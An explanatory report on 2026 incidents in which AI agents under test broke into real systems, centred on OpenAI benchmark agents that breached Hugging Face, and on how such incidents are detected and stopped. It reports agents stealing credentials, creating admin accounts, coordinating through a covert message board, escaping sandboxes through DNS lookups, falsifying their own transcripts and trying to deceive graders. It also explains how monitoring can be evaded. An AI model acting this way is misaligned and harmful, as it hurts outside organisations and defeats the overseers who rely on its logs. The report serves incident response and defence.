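Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in the last of these intervals. At 14:43 agents stole a set of access tokens, and they used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores passwords and keys, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took full control of the machine running Artifactory. By 17:00 they had created a new administrator account and replaced parts of the testing infrastructure with versions they controlled. At 17:34, three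 minutes before the first stop, an agent solved one of the challenges in the intended way.

The event table lists nothing between the alert and 14:43, so a team that stopped the runs would have prevented all of these steps whether it took half an hour or two hours. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI does not say when a person first looked at it, so outsiders can't tell how the delay was divided between paging someone, understanding the alert and deciding what to do.

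Stopping the first runs took five and a half hours, but the complete shutdown took ten days. During the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards. Later that day OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. It reported that all work with the internal model's family was shut down by 23 July, and that two days later it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it found one more saved version of a model from that family still running.

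### Two investigations of one incident

The companies had been in contact before they knew they shared a problem. After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI wrote as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI dates this message to 17 July, while Willison dates it to 16 July in his account of the talk.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. As a routine courtesy, they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. These three matches made the companies fairly sure that they were investigating the same event, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

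The late identification made little difference to containment at Hugging Face, because the company had already shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. The delay did more harm to OpenAI. On 13 July agents had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator credentials, and they left copies where other agents could read them. On 19 July agents running a different internal model found the copies and made themselves administrators again. If OpenAI had traced the intrusion to its own systems by 17 July, it would have had two days to replace the key.

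Hugging Face's disclosure described an autonomous system that seemed to be built on a security-research tool and that worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Given these hints, a company running thousands of sandboxed agents on a hacking benchmark could have checked whether any had contacted Hugging Face. The check would have taken little effort, though the reason to do it is easier to see in hindsight.

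### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. During six days on OpenAI's premises, the investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

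They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Over 50 agents were on the board within a few hours of its first message. One agent became a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others, some of whom gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the group. On 11 July, after agents had confirmed and shared a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds stopped their other work to pursue it. Hugging Face's published account mostly refers to "the agent", as if it had faced a single intruder.

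The investigators also disagree with both companies about the motive. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI describes them as looking for answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents didn't need answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the passing code for any task. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, says this took them less than four hours. But the agents wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the code, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This explanation is more convincing because it rests on the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have when it wrote its timeline.

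A disagreement about logs matters more to responders. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none of those attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7 percent, contain falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases they noticed were small tests, and the transcripts still showed how each trick was set up. The two statements may refer to different records. But Wijk and colleagues can't rule out subtler falsification that they missed, so a responder should not treat an agent's own transcript as complete evidence of what it did.

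They also found that a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator they had identified, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. They don't know why. Hugging Face did not cut access until the next day, so something other than its defences seems to have caused part of the slowdown in Sunday's count.

The investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. There was so much material that the investigators had much of it read by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone, though a company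 has little reason to invent mistakes of this kind.

### What caused the delays

Hugging Face emphasises the attackers' scale and speed. In excerpts skybrian collected in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says that a capable human could have found the same weaknesses, but that the agents tried so many paths that the successful one was hidden among thousands of failures. Automation therefore made the alerts harder to interpret. The stolen credentials also appeared on the message board just 26 minutes after the first leak, which left almost no time to revoke them before other agents could use them.

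Avoiding the long delays did not require a human to react in seconds. After the first leak, the agents needed eleven and a half hours to run a command at Hugging Face, and several more hours to take over its clusters. The company lost time that Saturday because nobody had raised the severity of its alerts or connected them.

OpenAI lost the eight days after 27 June because people who had seen the activity and broadly understood it decided it did not justify a stop. OpenAI is now defining who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves, which suggests that this was unclear before. The eleven and a half days from 8 July were mostly a failure of detection. OpenAI claims that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since installed, along with stricter paging rules, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it reached that conclusion already knowing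 what to look for. In the last few days before 20 July, the problem was attribution, because each company held part of the evidence.

Weekends probably made things worse. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, the 5 July discovery and the 19 July alert came on Sundays, and the agents took over Hugging Face's clusters between a Saturday afternoon and a Sunday morning.

A half-hour response on Saturday 11 July would still have allowed the agents some access, but at that day's average rate they would have taken only about 160 actions, most of them failures. They actually took about 12,700 between Saturday and Monday.

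## Detecting an AI incident and reaching someone who can act

An organisation can record every step of an attack and still fail to respond, as Hugging Face did on the Saturday when agents took over its clusters. A signal has to pass through collection, scoring, correlation, severity and paging before it reaches a responder, and it can stall at any of these five stages.

### From log entry to page

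In a hypothetical example, a program that normally converts uploaded files opens a command line for the first time, at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The machine logs the time, the account and the command. A collector then copies the log entry to a central store, because an intruder who controls the machine can alter the original.

Software then scores the entry, say 30 out of 100, and looks for related events, such as those that share a machine, an account or a network address. Under its severity rules, this organisation records events that score below 40 without taking further action, queues those from 40 to 79 for working hours, and pages someone for anything higher. The paging software phones the on-call engineer and, if nobody answers within five minutes, phones the next person on the list.

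Suppose the program also reads a stored credential (25 points), uses it to check its permissions (20) and connects to an unfamiliar website (15). None of the four events would enter the queue on its own, but their total of 90 would wake someone. The software can add up the scores only if it can link the events to the same program. The command line appears in the machine's log, the permission check in the cluster's log and the connection in the network's log, and each log may identify the program differently.

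Agents make it harder to correlate events because they can spread their work over many machines and attempts. Hugging Face's responders had to connect "thousands of low-signal events across several systems", according to the timeline quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. When the company later reconstructed the attack, it still sorted the 17,600 actions into 6,280 groups, an average of fewer than three actions per group. The agents also worked from short-lived sandboxes, so a rule that grouped events by sandbox would have split one campaign into many small ones.

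Slow attacks cause a similar problem. If the software only adds up the past hour's events, an agent that probes for three days may never reach the threshold for paging someone. SANS recommends severity rules for slow attacks that follow several paths and include no single critical event. Simply lowering the threshold quickly produces more alarms than people can handle.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

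Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, one of them harmful. Its monitor catches 95 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms a day, against an average of 0.95 true ones. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the false ones would take about 17 hours of work a day, and an engineer whose phone rang for each of them would soon stop trusting the alerts.

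The company could add a second monitor with the same error rates and page someone only if both flag a run. The table shows what happens if their errors are independent, and what happens if the second monitor also flags half of the harmless runs the first wrongly flagged.

| Rule for paging | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags the run | 0.95 | 100 | 105 |
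| Two independent monitors both flag it | 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Both flag it, but they share half their false alarms | 0.90 | 50 | 55 |
| Either of two independent monitors flags it | 0.998 | 199 | 199 |

Requiring two independent signals cuts false alarms by 99 percent, but the company then misses nearly 10 percent of harmful runs instead of 5 percent. It should therefore keep the single flags for someone to review during the day.

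Most of the benefit disappears when the signals are not independent. Two monitors that read the same log will often make the same mistake, and a software update that changes how thousands of legitimate jobs behave can trigger both. If an agent falsifies its transcript, every monitor that relies on the transcript may miss what it did. Pairing a monitor that reads the network log with one that reads the transcript is therefore better than using two that read the transcript. The company can check whether the monitors' errors are independent by counting how many harmless runs both flag. If they are, it should be about one in 10,000.

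By the same reasoning, several weak signals together can justify a page. Suppose a certain event is five times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones. Seeing it once raises the probability of harm from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,000, which is still too low to justify a page. Six independent events of this kind multiply the odds by 5⁶, or 15,625, and raise the probability to about 61 percent. But if one software update caused all six, they provide little more evidence of harm than a single event.

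One harmful run in 10,000 is a realistic rate for some workloads. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, led to unauthorised access to real organisations. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of those runs would have produced around 1,400 false alarms.

The rate was far higher in the AISI tests of July 2026, in which agents had open internet access and ran without some of their safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. If each was in a separate attempt, the same monitor would have produced about 18 true alarms and one false one. Paging someone for every flag would make sense in tests like these but not across a company's routine runs, so thresholds should depend on the workload.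 The signals have to change too. In a hacking test, a connection to a real company is strong evidence of an incident, but network scanning is not.

### Where the signals come from

Detection usually starts with network and identity logs, which record which machines connected to each other and which accounts did what. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends alerts for harmful outcomes: a data-processing program opens a command line, something collects credentials, someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, or a new program contacts an unusual destination. It advises keeping these alerts on even when an approved AI agent triggers them. This is sensible because an approved agent can do as much damage as an intruder.

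These logs can miss an incident. Activity under a stolen credential looks like the owner's until it becomes unusual, and traffic to a popular public site doesn't stand out. OpenAI found that its agents sent commands to compromised Hugging Face machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Monitoring can also cover the wrong channel. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a demonstration by the security company Check Point in which ChatGPT's sandbox blocked web requests but allowed the lookups that turn website names into network addresses. Those lookups could carry data out, a flaw OpenAI fixed in February 2026.

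An organisation can notice hostile automation more easily if it has a baseline, which is a record of what its own automation normally does. The SANS Internet Storm Center suggests looking for machine accounts that behave like a very fast, tireless human. OpenAI's decisive alert on 19 July was of this kind. But a baseline goes out of date whenever the organisation deploys something new, and research systems change constantly. A baseline can also include the attack as normal activity. OpenAI's agents had used Artifactory as a message board since May, so a baseline measured in June could have included those messages.

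Canaries avoid many false alarms. A canary is a decoy credential, file or machine that no legitimate user touches, so any use of it is suspicious. A security team might leave a fake cloud key in a configuration file and set an alert for any login attempt with it. If each decoy is unique, the alert also shows where the intruder found it. One such alert can be enough to page someone, provided that the team has excluded its own backup and scanning software from triggering it.

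SANS reports that Hugging Face's team said it should have had decoys in place. SANS argues that an agent issuing thousands of commands would trigger a decoy in the first hour, while a careful human would avoid it. SANS reports no test of this claim, but it is plausible for the July intrusion, in which agents collected credentials in bulk. OpenAI is now adding decoys to its research systems. However, a decoy only covers the place where someone put it, and some agents may learn to recognise decoys. An agent that misuses access it already has, as happened at PocketOS, may never touch one.

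Language models can sort the alerts that these sources produce, which is how Hugging Face caught the July intrusion. Elastic claims that AI agents cut its security team's triage time from 30 minutes to under 3. If that were true for every alert, 100 alerts would take under 5 hours instead of 50.

A model may also detect signs that the attacker is an AI system. Elastic lists these signs as repeating an action that has already succeeded, following a skilled attack with a malformed command, and searching for terms from a benchmark, among others. A similar list from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also includes invented details in the logs. Elastic advises using these signs only as context for other alerts, since ordinary software also repeats itself and produces errors.

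A model that sorts alerts may give a convincing but wrong reason to dismiss a real attack, and attackers can plant text in log entries to mislead it. A hosted model may also refuse to process attack material. The model should therefore be able to raise an alert's severity, but fixed rules should page someone for the worst alerts regardless of the model's output.

The organisation that runs an agent can also look for signs of an incident in the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while working. In Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the target was real in all four runs against one company, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package. A monitor reading any of these transcripts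 as the agent wrote it would have had clear grounds for an alert.

Monitoring an agent's stated reasoning can't replace monitoring its actions, though. Once Mythos 5 had concluded that its environment was fake, its later reasoning described a harmless exercise. An agent may also leave things out of its reasoning, especially if its developers penalised it during training for what it wrote there. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident were very explicit about their attempts to deceive the graders, but other models may not be. Hugging Face could not have used the models' reasoning, because it was on OpenAI's systems.

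### OpenAI's notification and paging rules

Before the intrusion, OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning focused mostly on its own staff's use of coding agents, and less on research. The company is now extending the monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors look for signs of behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards.

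When a monitor flags something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real incident within 30 minutes.

The notification goal covers only part of the delay, because it is measured from when the monitor surfaces the activity, not from when the agent begins it. OpenAI has not published how often it meets the goal or set a public time limit for the most severe pages. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face's stolen credentials 26 minutes after the first leak. A notification that took the full half hour would have come too late to prevent that, but many hours before the agents controlled any clusters.

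Other attacks leave less time. The Eurasia Review opinion article *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* cites a September 2026 report by the security firm GreyNoise on criminals who used AI to exploit print-management software. At one American high school, an attacker gained administrator control of the network seven minutes after getting in. The attackers did not gain that level of control at most of the victims GreyNoise identified.

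OpenAI is also developing severity levels for model behaviour. Attempts to cross a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to bypass another company's security will each require escalation. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Requiring escalation addresses a gap, since word of the message board had not reached the leaders responsible for incident response. After its agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI added monitoring meant to let staff intervene immediately, according to its chief strategy officer, quoted by Willison.

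OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot check this retrospective claim, and OpenAI has not published the monitor's false-alarm rate. A monitor can catch any past incident if its threshold is low enough, but staff may then ignore its alerts. A better test would be to run the monitor on incidents its designers had not seen, along with many ordinary runs.

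Even if the claim is right, paging someone might not have stopped the agents, because responders let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert.

### How long other incidents went unnoticed

Several other AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, and most of the known delays were much longer than Hugging Face's. The table includes cases up to early November.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When it became public |
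|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Not published; Google knew in July | 18 September |
| Meta's Muse Spark, one company | Not published | Not published | 5 August |
| Suspected AI agents, Library and Archives Canada (failed attempts) | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, an outside research lab | 28 September |
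| A researcher's agent, WorkOS | From 25 October | WorkOS, on 30 October | 2 November |

Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for roughly three to four months. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had found all three cases by the next day. The evidence had been in its transcripts since the spring, but nobody had looked for it until then. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not detected anything. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth case, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

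A detection only helps to stop an agent if whoever is running the agent hears about it. In one of the July cases, PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. But nobody at Anthropic connected the removal to one of the company's own tests.

Google's delay is less clear. Willison quotes press reports that Gemini broke into the three companies in May and that Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google knew in July, but the reports don't say who noticed first. The company says Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined the target was real.

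Meta has published even less. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that on 5 August Meta confirmed the intrusion. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague. Without the date of the intrusion, outsiders cannot calculate the delay.

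The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases all involved Irregular, an outside company that runs security tests for AI developers. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, a configuration error gave the models internet access they should not have had. A simple alert for any successful internet connection could have caught this, since the test machines were supposed to have no access. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

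Some cases that emerged in October had similar delays. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, and that Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police. On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that agents from several AI providers had accessed personal and confidential data at Indian organisations. According to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*, none of the organisations had noticed the access, and the agency learned of it from the providers.

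Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports an intrusion at WorkOS, which makes software infrastructure for developers. An agent first got into an internal sales tool on 25 October and retrieved customer records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries that day, traced them to the tool and removed public access to it. On 6 November it attributed the intrusion to a security researcher's agent, after the researcher came forward and said the agent had escaped a test environment. An alert based on query volume caught the bulk retrieval but missed the first five days of access. A decoy customer record might have given an earlier warning.

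These cases are a skewed sample. AI developers found many of them by searching their own records, which turns up intrusions that the victims had missed. A company that detects and blocks an agent within minutes may never learn that the intruder was an AI system, or have any reason to publish the case.

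## Stopping the activity before the facts are settled

An alert seldom proves that harm is under way, so someone has to decide whether to stop the activity while its cause is still uncertain. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this decision on 27 June 2026 and let a suspicious evaluation continue. The decision is easier if an organisation has already worked out how it can stop an activity, the downsides of each method and who may order it.

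### The available stops

The table lists six stops from narrow to broad. OpenAI used all of them between April 2025 and September 2026.

| Stop | What it ends | What can keep running | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one run | One agent or job | Other agents, and programs the agent installed elsewhere | The unfinished work |
| Halt every run of one type | All jobs that use, say, the same test | Other jobs on the same systems | Delay to a whole project |
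| Revoke credentials | Access through those passwords, tokens or keys | The agent itself, and access through credentials nobody knows it has | Legitimate programs that share the credentials fail |
| Cut outbound network access | Contact with outside systems | Activity inside the network | Software that needs outside services fails |
| Withdraw a model version | Use of that version through the developer's service | Other versions, and copies outside the service | Customers lose the version or fall back to another |
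| Lock the weights | New starts of the model from the stored files | Copies already running or stored elsewhere | All work that depends on the model stops |

A stopped agent can leave working tools behind. On 11 July, according to OpenAI, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's workers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Ending the run that installed it would have left the script in place for any other agent to use. Agents had also replaced a trusted container image, the package from which a machine starts a program, with their own version in OpenAI's Artifactory. A test machine that loaded the image would have run the agents' code even if the agents had stopped. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did.

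Ending a single run is enough only if the agent has stayed inside its own sandbox. If agents share tools or credentials, responders need to halt every run that could use them. OpenAI did this on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym entirely, and it is building tools to halt runs by type of workload, agent or test.

Revoking a credential can shut an intruder out of a system within seconds, but not if the intruder can issue new ones, as OpenAI's agents could after stealing Artifactory's signing key. Cutting outbound access works even if nobody knows which outside credentials the intruder holds, provided it covers every route. After the July intrusion, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) advised security leaders to block outbound connections by default for their riskiest agents within a week, and to set up an independent emergency shutdown. An agent with administrator access may be able to disable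 a shutdown that runs on the machines it controls.

Locking weights requires finding all the copies. OpenAI moved the saved versions of its internal model's family into restricted storage, removed the copies from their old locations and began changing the encryption keys, but still found one version running on 29 July. A developer that has published a model's weights can't lock the copies that others have downloaded. Tech Policy Press (2024) notes that developers have few or no ways to contain an incident involving such a model, so each organisation that downloaded it has to stop its own copy.

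### How likely the harm has to be

Let p be the probability that the suspected harm is real, C the cost of a needless stop and H the harm that waiting would cause. If the team stops, it wastes C only when the alarm is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. If it waits, its expected loss is pH. Stopping is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

Here are three invented cases with the same possible harm.

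| What the team would stop | C | H | Stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test run | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| A live service with an older version ready to take over | $200,000 | $5 million | 4% |
| A live service with no replacement | $2 million | $5 million | 29% |

The team rarely knows p, but it can estimate it roughly from the quality of its alerts. In the earlier example, where one of a company's 10,000 daily agent runs is harmful, a run flagged once has about a 0.9 percent chance of being harmful, just under the threshold for stopping the test run. Two independent flags raise the probability to about 47 percent, enough to justify stopping even the service with no replacement. If the two monitors share half their false alarms, the probability is under 2 percent, which justifies stopping only the test run.

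H is the extra harm caused by waiting for the facts before stopping, not the total harm of the incident. If an engineer can settle the question in two minutes, H may be small enough to justify waiting. If nobody can settle it before Monday, H is much larger. The formula also assumes that stopping prevents all of this extra harm. If shutting down the live service would prevent only half of the $5 million in harm, the threshold rises from 29 to 44 percent.

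Estimates of H can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For the test run, the threshold could therefore be anywhere from 0.1 to 9 percent. The organisation should set a rough threshold for each kind of activity in advance, so that a tired engineer doesn't have to work it out at night. Even with a rough threshold, stopping a test run would usually be the better choice.

### Test runs and live services

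A test run has no customers, and if its operators have saved its state, they can usually resume it later and lose little except time. A live service may be answering patients or processing payments, so stopping it can itself cause harm, including to people who had no part in the decision.

Operators of a live service can lower C by stopping only part of it. Tech Policy Press describes measures proposed by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A developer can block suspected users, limit how often people query the model, switch off a dangerous feature or restrict what the model may be used for. Shutting down the model is a last resort. If the developer can't identify the attackers, it can admit only users it has already vetted.

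A developer can also withdraw a model before anyone depends on it, which delays revenue but doesn't interrupt anyone's work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

Two withdrawals in 2025 took much longer. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI, the problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback was complete about five days after the release began and two days after OpenAI first acted.

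In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed a software change from the night of 7 July that had given the chatbot outdated instructions, and said the underlying model was not the cause. The company disabled Grok's replies on X about 16 hours after the change; locking the model's weights would have stopped far more than necessary.

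Stopping a whole research programme is much more disruptive than stopping a single test run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, while work on customer-facing products continued. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, meeting the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to the company's research. The 1 percent threshold applies to one run and would be far too low for a pause of this size.

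### Stops authorised in advance

A pre-authorised stop is a shutdown that a named person or a program already has the authority to carry out immediately. It removes most of the time a team would otherwise spend looking for a manager who can decide.

More disruptive stops should require more authority. An on-call engineer should be able to end test runs, revoke an agent's credentials and cut a test network's outbound access without asking anyone. Shutting down a live service might also require a duty manager's approval, with a deputy who can act if the manager doesn't answer. Programs should carry out only narrow, easily reversed stops. Restarting should require a separate approval, since OpenAI's evaluations were running again on 7 July, two days after responders had found that agents had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI is now defining decision rights, including who may approve a restoration.

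OpenAI already lets the responders it pages end an experiment, and it requires them to pause anything they can't clear within 30 minutes. Because unresolved doubt is enough reason to pause, responders don't have to agree that harm is likely or estimate how severe it would be.

The rule doesn't help if no one is available to apply it. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came early on a Sunday morning, and the first runs stopped more than five hours later. In its August report, the company said it was working on a system to terminate evaluations automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short period.

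On 11 July, a team could have met the 30-minute limit and still paused the run too late. At 04:35 an agent uploaded the file that made a Hugging Face system disclose its credentials, and by 05:04 those credentials were on the agents' message board. If the upload had triggered an immediate page, a team that used its full 30 minutes would have paused the run at 05:05, one minute too late. If the notification had also taken 30 minutes, which is OpenAI's goal, the pause would have come at 05:35.

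The rule could still have prevented most of the intrusion, because the agents ran no commands on Hugging Face's workers until 16:07. But the pause would have had to cover every run with access to the message board, not just the one that stole the credentials, because any agent on the board could use them by 05:04.

Half an hour is enough time to discuss an alert if it comes earlier in the attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. An organisation could reasonably allow 30 minutes to discuss a suspected escape but stop runs automatically when an agent obtains another company's credentials.

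### Objections to stopping early

Stopping on weak evidence causes many needless interruptions. At the test run's threshold of 1 percent, a team would make about 99 needless stops for each useful one. At $50,000 each, they would cost $4.95 million, nearly as much as the $5 million of harm that the useful stop prevents. Researchers who lose work every week may also look for ways around the monitor. The best remedy is to make stops reversible. If pausing and resuming a run costs $5,000, the 99 needless stops cost about $500,000.

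An attacker could also cause a shutdown on purpose. If any use of a decoy password takes a company's service offline, an attacker who finds the password can cause an outage whenever they like. Automatic stops should therefore apply only to the account, run or machine that triggered the alarm. An attacker using a stolen account can still get its owner locked out, but that is much less disruptive than an outage.

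Stopping the activity can also destroy evidence. Switching off a machine erases its memory, and many sandboxes delete their files when they close. A responder can instead suspend the machine and take a snapshot, a copy of its memory and disk. If the copy takes ten minutes and data is leaving the network, the responder should cut the connection first. OpenAI handled this well on 5 July, when it took Artifactory offline but kept its storage.

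The objection to automated responders is harder to answer, because they can make mistakes as quickly as they can stop things. An automated responder with permission to delete storage could repeat the PocketOS incident while trying to contain one. It should be able to suspend a run or block an account, but not delete data or restart what it stopped. These limits reduce the damage from a false alarm but don't help when the program misses a real incident. OpenAI's next incident included errors of that kind.

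### The September 2026 incident

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on the company's report. The agent's task was to find information about the writer of a blog post, and it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed, it found that domain-name lookups still reached the live internet and used them to send questions to a public chatbot.

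Its test question was about the capital of France. When the correct answer came back, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or open a wider connection through the same route.

Business Today reports that a monitor flagged the access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. Detecting and paging took about 18 of the roughly 170 minutes, and nearly all the rest was spent understanding what was happening and deciding what to do.

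OpenAI said that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the run didn't need to stop. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the team should have paused the run two hours earlier. A written rule evidently isn't enough if responders don't know whether they or a program should stop the run.

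OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through domain-name lookups. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says the monitoring system had not rated all of them at the expected severity. Some reviews had also taken an agent's failure to get the information it sought as evidence that it had not reached the outside service, even though its requests had left the sandbox. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening.

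The visible harm was slight and might not have justified a broad stop on its own. OpenAI instead looked at its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to run. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which was no longer true. The company paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved. A failed safety assumption is a good trigger for a stop because responders can check an assumption much faster than they can estimate harm.

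OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind for a frontier model. OpenAI also had its own agents look for ways out of the research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. An 11-day pause would have begun on 20 September, so the Tribune's count seems to start with the first stopped run, and the wider pause may have been shorter.

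The models now train without internet access, but outside confirmation of the repairs is incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and hidden actions would not trigger an automatic stop that depends on that monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

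### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced a central stop system for its research, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room gives each research job an identification number, and that any job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The job attaches its number to every request for model output. Before answering, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.

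To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system marks its number as stopped. Control Room then refuses permission for the job's next requests, and the model produces no more output for it. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software caches recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

OpenAI put the control at this point because researchers write and change their own job code, which makes the code a poor place for a critical safeguard. As a result, the job's code keeps running after the model has stopped, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes. This may help investigators, since the job's files and memory can survive. But a script that an agent has already started could keep copying data without further output from the model, so responders may still need to cut the job's network access.

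If Control Room fails, it denies all requests for model output until it is working again. According to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to frontier research when OpenAI announced the system, and the company was extending it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside Control Room. Such checks would have been useful on 29 July.

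An attacker who disabled Control Room could therefore halt OpenAI's research. That risk is acceptable in research, but the same design in a live service would let attackers cut off every customer. OpenAI uses separate systems to take down its customer-facing models.

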